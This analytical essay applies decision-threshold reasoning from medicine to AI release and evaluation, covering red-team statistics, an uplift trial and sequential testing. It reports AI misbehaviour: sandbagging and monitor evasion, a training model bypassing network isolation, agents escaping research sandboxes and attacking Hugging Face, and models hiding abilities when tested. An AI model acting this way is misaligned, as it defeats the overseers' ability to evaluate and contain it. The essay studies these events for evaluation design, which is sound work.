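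By then the probability that Astra could carry out severe attacks was close to 1, and a physician that sure of a diagnosis would treat. OpenAI released the model two days later. The release fits the threshold model only if the safeguards count as the treatment. The remaining uncertainty was whether Astra would carry out severe attacks despite its safeguards, and the company had to choose again between restricting, evaluating further and releasing.

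OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In one test, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards were meant to catch some of the requests it failed to refuse. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow.

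The documents also include evidence against release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It could deliberately perform badly in an evaluation without being detected when researchers told it to, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. However, in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks done inside the company, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

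The company warned that its precautions could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and tasks that seem unrelated to security. These interruptions are part of H.

The announcements of 1 and 3 September don't state a probability of severe harm with the safeguards in place, or what probability would have been too high for release. Outsiders can follow OpenAI's reasoning about capability in some detail, but they can't tell how close the release decision was to the company's threshold.

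### Decisions since October 2026

OpenAI's later decisions confirm that a Critical rating does not by itself determine who can use a model.

| Model | Cyber rating | Access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Critical | Wide, with advanced cyber work limited to testers at first |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (October) | Critical | Several classes of ChatGPT subscriber, and developers |
| GPT-6 Cyber (November) | Critical | A select group of approved customers |

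Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra keeps the protections built for Astra. Terra costs $1 per million input tokens, the chunks of text a model reads. Less than two months after the first Critical designation, OpenAI was selling a model at that level for routine office work, giving the example of copying invoices into accounting software.

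GPT-6 Cyber is for authorised research into software flaws, so it would be useless if it refused all requests for such research. OpenAI instead limited who could use it and trained it to attack only authorised targets. Riley reports a test that surrounded a difficult task with tempting, easily broken services. Without safety instructions, the model acted outside its authorised scope in 0.07 percent of runs, compared with 5.51 percent for its predecessor. It also found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high severity. Mozilla has repaired many of them, a benefit that would have been lost if OpenAI had withheld the model from everyone.

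OpenAI also held a model back. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. The post divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. This replaces a single release decision with a series of decisions, each with its own B and H. In the research stage, OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access because it cannot yet rely on them to behave as intended.

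An incident in September shows why the first stage needs its own threshold. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same post, a model in training bypassed its network isolation on 20 September and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Stopping a model quickly reduces the harm from internal testing, so testing is worthwhile over a wider range, but nobody could use this control on a model whose weights had been published.

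By December, OpenAI was proposing thresholds for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news article, reports that the company's leaders want developers to prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. The main measures would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations.

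Perplexity gives little information about any particular danger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity may therefore be suitable as a first filter to identify models that need closer study, which is the role Koessler and colleagues give to computing power. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

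### What to do when the evidence is inconclusive

These proposals raise the question of which side has to produce evidence. One possible rule restricts a system only on confident evidence that it is dangerous, and another restricts it unless the developer can rule the danger out. In the threshold model, each rule implies a judgement about B and H. Requiring 95 percent confidence in danger before restricting a system implies that a needless restriction is 19 times as bad as a missed danger, while requiring 95 percent confidence in safety before leaving it unrestricted implies the reverse.

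Several arguments could justify a high threshold, under which a developer restricts a system only on confident evidence of danger. A general-purpose system has broad benefits, and restricting it takes useful tools from defenders as well as attackers. If rivals offer similar systems, restricting one prevents little harm. Use also reveals faults that evaluations miss, and OpenAI concluded from its trial of the long-running model that gradual deployment had value. These arguments are strongest when the danger is modest and the developer can reverse the release.

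They are much weaker for the harms that OpenAI's framework covers, which are severe and either immediate or impossible to remedy. If B is 99 times H, even strong evidence of safety might not bring the probability of danger below the 1 percent threshold. A system may also perform badly in an evaluation on purpose. For such cases, the framework suggests assuming a conservative upper limit on the system's abilities.

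Another argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it gives companies a reason to look for danger. If outsiders must prove that a system is dangerous, a company can avoid restrictions by not looking, whereas a company that must show safety has to examine the system before releasing it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers show safety through a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough. Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* now holds that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier model training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

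"Cannot rule out" is an incomplete rule. No evaluation lowers a probability to zero, so taken literally the rule would hold back every capable system indefinitely. It is usable only with a probability threshold, which should depend on how much would be lost by restricting the system. On 7 August OpenAI had only suspicions about Astra, but pausing some internal work for a few weeks was a small loss compared with withholding the model permanently. If such a pause would avert 2 units of harm from a dangerous model and lose 0.04 units if the model were harmless, it would be worthwhile at any probability of danger above about 2 percent. Permanent withholding would need far more evidence, so a developer can reasonably apply a precautionary rule to the pause and a stricter standard of proof to a permanent ban.

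Developers who bear the burden also control most of the evidence. ITPro reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four outside organisations, including METR, access to its internal models and systems. Apollo Research will study whether models could work covertly against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Their findings could make the company's estimates of *p* more credible, but someone still has to decide how much public harm a given benefit justifies.

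## When an AI evaluation can change the decision

An AI evaluation, like a throat swab, is worth doing only if some result would lead to a different action. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, therefore advise evaluators to identify the decision before they design the test. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow a system that might help software developers attack the infrastructure companies they work for. Testing how well the system researches a target from outside would help this official little, because employees already know the target. Gekker and colleagues also want experts to agree beforehand what level of ability is dangerous, so that they don't argue about it once the results are in.

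The decision also determines which version of a system to test. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, explain that tests without safeguards estimate what attackers could do if they bypassed the safeguards or stole the model. Tests with safeguards estimate what attackers could do through the company's ordinary service. If a model has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses to use them, a company might offer it on its own computers but should not publish its weights. Evidence of reliable refusal can therefore change the decision to offer the service, but not the decision to publish the weights. Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely tested both versions.

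### What a clean run of prompts can show

Red-teaming means trying to make a model produce harmful output. One common method is to send the model a fixed list of prompts and count the harmful answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a run with no harmful answers should change an evaluator's beliefs. The paper is a single-author preprint from a security company's research group, and Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary.

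Suppose a dangerous system gives harmful answers to a share *p*₁ of prompts, and an acceptable one to a smaller share *p*₀. A clean run of *n* prompts then has

likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used list, has 520 prompts. If a dangerous system gives harmful answers at a rate of 0.001 per prompt and a safe one at 0.0005, the likelihood ratio of a run with no harmful answers is 0.77. After such a run, a developer who thought a system had a 30 percent chance of being dangerous would lower that estimate to about 25 percent. With B = 9 and H = 1, the treatment threshold is 10 percent, so the developer would still restrict the system. One harmful answer would raise the probability to 40 percent, and more would raise it further. The developer would restrict the system whatever the result, so the run has no value for this decision.

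It would take about 2,700 prompts without a harmful answer to bring the probability that the system is dangerous down to the 10 percent threshold. Even that run would be worth nothing, because at the threshold releasing the system is no better than restricting it. An acceptable system would also get through that many prompts without a harmful answer only about a quarter of the time. A longer run that allows some failures is more useful. With 10,000 prompts, the developer could release the system if it gave no more than 5 harmful answers. An acceptable system would then pass 62 percent of the time and a dangerous one 7 percent. The run would be worth 0.25 units before subtracting its cost, compared with 0.7 for perfect information.

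The 520-prompt run is useful only if the developer is nearly undecided. If any harmful answer counts as a positive result, the run's sensitivity is 0.41 and its specificity is 0.77. With a test cost of 0.05, the middle zone, where the result can change the decision, extends from 7.2 to 11.8 percent.

The same list is much more informative about common harms. If the two rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, a clean run lowers the probability of danger from 30 to 3 percent, and the developer should release the system. A run with one harmful answer would still lower it to 5.9 percent, because a dangerous system would give about five on average. Kaur therefore argues that safety benchmarks work for common harms but not for rare ones, and rejects the view that they are close to worthless.

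Kaur also calculates how many clean prompts a regulator would need if releasing an unsafe model were 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator would release the model when the odds that it is dangerous are at most 1 to 100, which is the treatment threshold for B/H = 100. The table is based on even starting odds and the assumption that an acceptable system has half the harm rate of a dangerous one.

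| Harm rate of a dangerous system | Clean prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough only for the first row. The required numbers depend on rates that Kaur assumed rather than measured, and on how much the two kinds of system differ. If an acceptable system gave no harmful answers, the developer in the running example would need about 1,350 clean prompts, rather than 2,700, to reach the threshold.

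### Why a high attack success rate can mislead

Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team adapts its attacks to the model's answers, and succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones. Its campaign is as accurate as the throat swab. If the campaign fails, the probability of danger falls from 30 to 4.5 percent. Kaur calculates that, at the lower pair of harm rates, a fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence.

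Suppose another team also succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous systems, but against 85 percent of acceptable ones. A failed campaign by this team lowers the probability that the system is dangerous only to 22 percent. Its Youden index is 0.05, so the campaign is worth at most 0.045 units, less than the test cost of 0.05. The two teams succeed equally often against dangerous systems, so Kaur argues that evaluators should judge a procedure by how well it discriminates between dangerous and acceptable systems.

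Kaur measures the strength of a clean result, but the result's value also depends on how often it occurs. Five failed campaigns in a row by the second team would lower the probability of danger to 5.3 percent. But an acceptable system would resist all five in only about one of every 13,000 such series, so a developer could hardly count on this result.

To estimate a team's success rate against dangerous systems, evaluators need a reference model they know has the dangerous ability. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the rate. The rate against acceptable systems is harder to estimate, because someone must first establish that a model is acceptable.

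### Repeated prompts and unrealistic ones

Kaur's formula assumes that the answers are independent given the true state. But benchmarks often contain many prompts reworded from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If the prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, Kaur's approximate correction divides the number of prompts by 3.4. The 520 prompts then count as about 153 independent ones, and a clean run lowers the probability of danger from 30 percent to only 28 percent. The developer would need about 9,200 clean prompts to reach 10 percent.

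The same problem affects human attackers. An expert who makes a hundred attempts, adapting each one to the previous answer, has run one trial rather than a hundred. The evaluator has to start again with a different person, who shares no information with the first, to get a second trial.

A clean run is also weak evidence about prompts unlike those on the list. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries, so the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. The benchmark prompts may still resemble real attacks, which matter more for severe harms, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' prompts to compare them with.

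### A randomised trial in a biology laboratory

Evaluators can also measure whether a model helps people do something dangerous. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether a novice using such a model could do the laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use leading language models without the filters that normally block harmful answers. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

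Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This is compatible with anything from a three-quarters reduction in novices' success rate to more than a doubling. The researchers had planned the trial for success rates of 40.4 percent with models and 18.8 percent without. With so few successes, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

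Whether this result changes a decision depends on how much help counts as dangerous. Suppose a developer would restrict models that double a novice's odds of success, and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its models do. If models had no effect, each of the nine successes would be about equally likely to come from either group. If they doubled the odds, about two-thirds of the successes should come from the group with models. The actual split, four with models and five without, is about 0.42 times as probable under a doubling as under no effect. This lowers the probability of a doubling from 30 to 15 percent, and the developer still restricts the models. If only a tripling of the odds counted as dangerous, the same result would lower the probability from 30 to 6.5 percent, and the developer would release them.

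Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the group with models, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, though this difference could be due to chance. More of its members also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in an analysis they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

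Computer-based tests gave very different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On three of the four sets of questions that experts had also answered, novices with models were more accurate than the experts. If laboratory skill is the main obstacle for a would-be attacker, these tests will flag many models that would not enable an attack, so their specificity is low. The tests are more relevant if the obstacle is planning or finding the right information.

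The laboratory trial could still have produced a result that mattered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters predicted a finding of fivefold help in a future repeat of the trial would be associated with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Evidence that goes stale

Hong and colleagues ran their trial from June to August 2025 and published it in February 2026. By then, developers had replaced the models it tested. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the trial, and the researchers gave participants access to them partway through. The researchers warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst risk from the most advanced models.

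Later evidence supports that warning. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reports an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations, of the participants' conversations. The models of 2025 often gave incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. A chart with the article shows this kind of advice becoming more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. One reason for the low success rate has therefore weakened, although better advice would not necessarily make novices good at laboratory work.

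A clean result for an old model can be adjusted for this. If *p* is the probability of danger after the evaluation and *g* is the probability that a newer model has since gained the dangerous ability, then

probability for the newer model = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *g*

Suppose an evaluation as accurate as the swab lowered the probability from 30 to 4.5 percent. If *g* is 10 percent, the probability for the newer model is 14 percent, which is above the treatment threshold again. The old result justifies releasing the newer model only if *g* is below about 5.7 percent. A finding that a model has a dangerous ability usually stays relevant for longer, because a newer model is more likely to keep an ability than to lose it.

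Slow evaluations are also less useful because fewer decisions remain by the time they finish. A trial that ends after a model's release can affect only whether to withdraw the model and what to do about later ones. Researchers can get more evidence in the same time by recording how far each participant gets, as Hong and colleagues did, because participants who never finish then contribute information too.

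### What makes an evaluation miss a danger

An evaluation can miss a dangerous ability because the evaluators fail to bring it out, which researchers call weak elicitation. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, so the novices were not getting the best answers available. A test that relies on such users will underestimate what a more skilled person could do with the same model. Bowen and colleagues conclude that evaluations can give only a lower bound on a model's risks.

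*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators are further limited because they often can only send prompts and read the answers, without seeing the model's internal workings. They also tend to have days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper argues that with more access, information and time, evaluators would miss fewer dangers and raise fewer false alarms.

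Suppose weak elicitation lowers an evaluation's sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.5 while its specificity stays at 0.9. A clean result then lowers the probability of danger from 30 percent to 19 percent, instead of to 4.5 percent. With a test cost of 0.05, the range of probabilities where the evaluation is worth running shrinks from 1.8–47 percent to 3.3–16 percent. At 30 percent, the developer should therefore restrict the system without running the evaluation, though better elicitation would make it worth running.

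A model may also recognise a test and underperform on purpose. Kaur points out that if the model under test does this but the reference model doesn't, evaluators will overestimate their test's sensitivity.

More prompts do not solve this problem if the model follows the same policy throughout the test. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a dangerous system would recognise the test and answer every prompt safely. Even if acceptable systems always passed, the likelihood ratio of a clean run would be at least 0.4, however long the run. A clean run could then lower the probability of danger from 30 percent only to about 15 percent. It could lower it to 10 percent only if the chance of such concealment were below about 26 percent. Evaluators who think concealment is more likely than that need other evidence, such as evidence from the model's internal workings.

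### Whether models look for safety evidence

A model that acts on someone's behalf may itself have to decide whether to gather evidence first. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tests how models make this decision with a benchmark called SAFE, which puts a model in charge of launching another AI system, such as an assistant that helps hospitals decide which emergency patients to see first. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed one loses 150, and cancelling earns nothing. Before deciding, the model can inspect a safety report, usually by giving up some points.

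In the main version of the test, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected the report in 96 percent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72 percent, GPT-5.5 in 68 percent and o3 in 48 percent. All four inspected it more often when the possible problem was more serious. For o3, the rate rose from 15 percent for negligible problems to 89 percent for the most serious ones.

Having to give up points to see the evidence also had a strong effect on how often models inspected it. In a separate experiment with 50 selected scenarios, all four models always inspected the evidence when they gave up no points and did not have to fix any problems they found. When they had to give up 60 points but still did not have to fix problems, the rate fell to 72 percent for Opus, 33 percent for GPT-5.5, 32 percent for Sonnet and 18 percent for o3. When they gave up no points but had to fix any problems, which might delay or cancel the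 launch, o3 inspected only 40 percent of the time and Sonnet 90 percent, while Opus and GPT-5.5 still always inspected.

The stated probability of a problem had much less effect. Raising it from 10 to 70 percent increased the inspection rate by 14 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 21 for Sonnet and 13 for o3, while Opus stayed close to 100 percent. Tafveez contrasts this with the models' explanations, which nearly always weighed costs against benefits. Sonnet mentioned an increase in the probability in more than 90 percent of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30 percent of those cases.

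However, a weak response to probability is not necessarily a mistake. If every problem in the report would make the launch fail, the value of perfect information is as follows.

| Probability of a problem | Best action without the report | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Launch | 15 points |
| 40% | Either | 60 points |
| 70% | Cancel | 30 points |

The report is worth most when the probability is 40 percent, because without it neither launching nor cancelling is clearly better. At 70 percent, the model should cancel the launch unless the report is reassuring. In the main test, inspecting the report deducted 0, 10, 30 or 60 points. At both 10 and 70 percent, the report is worth more than the deduction only when the deduction is 0 or 10 points, so a model that maximised its expected points would inspect about equally often in both cases. It would inspect most often at 40 percent,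 and o3 did inspect slightly more often at 40 than at 70 percent.

The same calculation makes it look reasonable for a model to check less often when the report deducts more points. A report that deducts 60 points is never worth more than that, so a model that skips it may be following the points in its instructions. Those points may leave out much of the harm to patients or customers. If so, an operator who wants the model to check more often should correct the points or make the check compulsory. The calculation is only approximate, because some problems in the scenarios are too minor to make a launch fail and the model can also launch with a partial fix.

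The description of the evidence changed the models' decisions in ways the payoffs can't explain. Tafveez selected cases in which the models had skipped vague background records, then described the evidence as a named safety report. This changed 48 to 80 percent of the decisions, depending on the model, although the stated probability and seriousness of a problem stayed the same.

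## Overtesting and deferral without end

The formulas for the middle zone cover only one test. If the result leaves a physician undecided, she can order another test, and then another. A developer can likewise keep evaluating an AI system, so both need a rule for when to stop.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald worked out such a rule during the Second World War for inspecting manufactured goods. The inspector sets two bounds on the odds in advance, updates the odds after each observation, and stops once the odds pass either bound. *On optimal quantization rules for some problems in sequential decentralized detection* describes the version closest to the threshold model. In this version, every observation has the same cost, and the best plan minimises the expected sum of these costs and the loss from a wrong decision.

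As *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) explains, Wald and Wolfowitz proved that the sequential probability ratio test needs no more observations on average than any other test with error rates as low, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) proves that this average is finite if the observations are informative and, given the true state, independent of one another.

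Suppose a physician has only a poor throat test, which is right 60 percent of the time for infected and uninfected patients alike. A positive result multiplies the odds of infection by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and a negative result divides them by 1.5. A positive and a negative cancel out, so only the difference between the number of positives and negatives matters. The patient starts with a 10 percent chance of infection. The physician decides to send her home once the probability is below 2 percent and to treat her once it is above 50 percent. Five more negatives than positives bring the probability down to 1.4 percent, and six more positives than negatives bring it up to 56 percent.

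These two stopping points determine how often the physician will be wrong. Any series of results that ends at the upper bound is 1.5⁶ = 11.4 times as probable for an infected patient as for an uninfected one. Any series that ends at the lower bound is 1.5⁵ = 7.6 times as probable for an uninfected patient as for an infected one. Together, these ratios imply that an infected patient reaches the upper bound 88 percent of the time and an uninfected patient 7.7 percent of the time. The whole series therefore works like a single test with a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.92.

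The average number of tests follows from a result known as Wald's equation:

average number of tests = average final difference / average change per test

For an infected patient, the average final difference is 0.878 × 6 − 0.122 × 5 = 4.66. Each test changes the difference by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, so she needs an average of 4.66/0.2 = 23.3 tests. The same calculation gives 20.8 for an uninfected patient. If one patient in ten is infected, the average across all patients is 21. To make as few mistakes, a physician who fixed the number of tests in advance would need about 40 for every patient.

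### When testing costs more than the answer is worth

At a loss of 0.05 units per test, 21 tests add up to a loss of 1.05 units. Learning the true state for certain would be worth only 0.9 units to this patient, so the physician would do better to treat her or send her home at once. The bounds of 2 and 50 percent are too far apart for such a weak test.

The next table compares several stopping rules. The gain is the improvement in treatment decisions before subtracting the cost of the tests.

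| Stopping rule | Average tests | Gain | Test costs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one test | 1 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Below 5% or at 20% | 3.8 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Below 2% or above 50% | 21 | 0.72 | 1.05 | −0.33 |
| Below 2% or above 95% | 27 | 0.78 | 1.37 | −0.59 |

The second rule, the best available with this test, is to stop as soon as one kind of result outnumbers the other by two. Its bounds are still wider than the middle zone for a single poor test, which runs from 7.8 to 13 percent. After one positive result, the patient has a 14 percent chance of infection. One more test would not be worth doing if the physician had to act on it immediately, but it becomes worthwhile because she can follow it with another.

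An average also doesn't show how many tests the longest cases need. With bounds of 2 and 50 percent, about 6 percent of patients would need more than 50 tests.

A testing plan is worse than acting now if the expected cost of its tests exceeds the value of perfect information. In this example, that value is 0.9 and each test costs 0.05, so the limit is 18 tests on average.

### Why deferral continues

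Delay is easy to leave out of *h*, the loss from each test. If each poor throat test takes a day, and a day's delay adds an average loss of 0.1 units to the 0.05 for the test itself, *h* is 0.15 and the physician should test once and then act. If she counts only the 0.05, she will follow the second rule in the table, and her patients will lose an average of 0.23 units each instead of gaining 0.03.

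Repeated tests may also share their errors. Suppose the throat test responds to a lasting feature of the patient, so every repeat gives the same result as the first. The first result moves the probability to 6.9 or 14 percent, and later ones add nothing. A physician who understands this but insists on reaching 2 or 50 percent will never stop testing. One who wrongly treats the repeats as independent will stop after six positives, believing that the chance of infection is 56 percent when it is 14. *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* notes that, without independence, Wald's two-bound rule is not generally the best.

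AI evaluations share errors if the model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026, showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). In the earlier example of a system that might hide its abilities during a test, no number of clean results could lower the probability of danger to the treatment threshold, so a developer waiting for that would wait indefinitely.

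Bounds set by habit have a similar effect. Scientists often ask for 95 percent confidence, and the last row of the table shows the result of using that standard for the throat test. Compared with an upper bound of 50 percent, the 95 percent bound adds 0.32 units of testing and improves decisions by only 0.06.

Sometimes the object changes faster than anyone can test it. Let *g* be the chance that each new version of an AI system has gained a dangerous ability, and let *L* be the likelihood ratio of a clean result. If every version gets one test and every result is clean, the odds of danger settle at

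*g* × *L* / (1 − *g* − *L*)

When *g* is 5 percent and the evaluation is as weak as the poor throat test (*L* = 2/3), this is a probability of 10.5 percent. A developer who starts at 30 percent and restricts any system above 10 percent could therefore see a hundred clean results in a row and still not release the system. With an evaluation as accurate as the good swab (*L* = 1/9), the probability settles at 0.7 percent. The developer can solve this problem with more accurate tests but not with more tests of the same quality.

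A strict retesting rule can make endless deferral more likely. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) proposes a system for companies deciding whether to adopt an AI tool. Any change to the model, its prompts, its tools, its safeguards or its human reviewers triggers a new evaluation. The rule is sound in principle because each change could alter the results, but a company that changes something every week and needs a month for each evaluation will never finish one.

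Finally, the person deciding may be blamed for a wrong action but not for waiting. Suppose a physician bears the full blame for either mistake but feels only a tenth of the burden of testing, so that her *h* is 0.005. Her best plan is to keep testing until negatives outnumber positives by 7 or positives outnumber negatives by 11, which takes about 36 tests on average. Her patients would lose 0.94 units each. If she felt none of the burden of testing, she would never have a reason to stop.

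### Too many tests and too few

Needless tests are hard to count, because a negative result does not show that a test was needless. In the threshold model, a test is needless if its expected value beforehand was less than its cost. When the chance of infection is 10 percent, for example, 82 of every 100 swabs are negative, even though the expected value of each swab is 14 times its cost.

Health researchers define overuse more broadly. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe it as providing a service that is unlikely to lengthen or improve life, does more harm than good, or would not have been wanted by a fully informed patient. Underuse is failing to provide a good-value service that is highly likely to help and that a fully informed patient would have wanted. They cite estimates, for tests and treatments combined, that more than 30 percent of US care is inappropriate and that patients receive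 only 55 percent of the services they need.

If both estimates counted services in the same way, and all appropriate care were needed, for every 100 services patients needed they would receive 55, miss 45 and get about 24 others they didn't need. Missed care would be more common than unneeded care and, in many cases, more harmful. A general campaign to reduce testing could therefore do harm unless it distinguished between patients inside and outside the middle zone.

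The same test can also be overuse for one patient and not for another. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that annual mammograms over ten years prevent about one breast cancer death per 1,000 women over 50, but cause 50 to 200 false alarms and 2 to 10 unnecessary breast removals. Some women would accept those harms and others would not, so nobody can call these mammograms needless without asking the women.

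Overtesting can also be measured more narrowly, by comparing clinicians' decisions with their own standards. In the cough study by Ebell and colleagues, physicians who learned the calculated probability of pneumonia were about five times as likely to shift towards less testing and treatment as towards more. Much of their excess testing and treatment therefore came from overestimating the probability of disease, and better estimates would reduce that excess without changing the physicians' values.

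Medical guideline panels that wait for good evidence can also harm patients. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite a study of 456 recommendations by 116 World Health Organization panels, in which about 55 percent of the strong recommendations relied on low-quality or very low-quality evidence. Such recommendations may lead to overuse, but Djulbegovic and colleagues also report that only about a fifth of medical recommendations have consistent, high-quality evidence behind them. If panels refused to recommend anything without such evidence, doctors would have no advice on most questions, and some patients would go without treatments that work.

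### When reviewers cannot keep up

A deferred case is resolved only when a reviewer reaches it. In the earlier example, a machine that distinguishes Qs from Os and scans 1,000 marks a day would reject about 330 at a rejection threshold of 0.2 and 521 at 0.1. If the clerks can check 400 a day, the stricter threshold adds 121 marks to the backlog daily. After 20 working days, the clerks would be six days behind.

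Delays grow sharply even before the clerks reach their limit, because some marks arrive in clusters and some take longer to read. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from arrival to decision is 1 divided by the difference between daily capacity and daily arrivals. With a capacity of 400, raising arrivals from 360 to 396 a day increases the average time tenfold, from a fortieth of a day to a quarter. The loss from rejecting a mark therefore depends on how many others the machine rejects, whereas Chow's rule uses a fixed value.

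Rushed reviewers may also make more mistakes. Suppose a heavy workload lowers a medical reviewer's sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.6 while her specificity stays at 0.9. For the sore throat, the range of probabilities in which referral is worthwhile shrinks from 1.8–47 percent to 2.7–19 percent. A hospital should therefore refer fewer patients to an overloaded reviewer, because responding to her mistakes with more referrals would make the problem worse.

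AI can increase the number of cases waiting for review even when it saves time on each one. Ali and colleagues report that in a pilot at a global bank, the time analysts spent refining a procedure document fell from an estimated 27.4 hours to 2.9. At that rate, an analyst could finish fewer than three documents in an eight-hour day, however quickly the model drafted them. The paper also cites a survey of 306 people who run AI agents, most of whom let an agent take only a few steps before a person intervenes.

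Ali and colleagues suggest inserting known mistakes into reviewers' work, then recording what share the reviewers catch and how many minutes they spend on each task. Repeating this at different workloads would show when extra deferrals start to reduce accuracy. Measuring reviewers would also avoid the common assumption that a system is safe because a person checks its output.

### OpenAI's open-ended pauses

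OpenAI twice stopped work in 2026 without announcing an end date. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On 18 August, OpenAI said its largest planned training run would stay on hold while smaller runs provided more evidence about the models' behaviour and the company's safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

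The second pause followed the incident of 20 September, in which a model got round its network isolation to query a public chatbot. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes the company as saying it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company also expected to pause again as AI developed. Its condition for resuming is incomplete as a stopping rule because it specifies neither a probability nor a test for deciding when the company is confident enough.

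The company's technical report gave more specific conditions. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, OpenAI would first confirm that it had closed the gap in its network restrictions, and then do more red-teaming. Outsiders could in principle check the first condition. The second included no number of attacks that had to fail and no plan for what would happen if some succeeded.

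OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and some succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in the company's own settings, which let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

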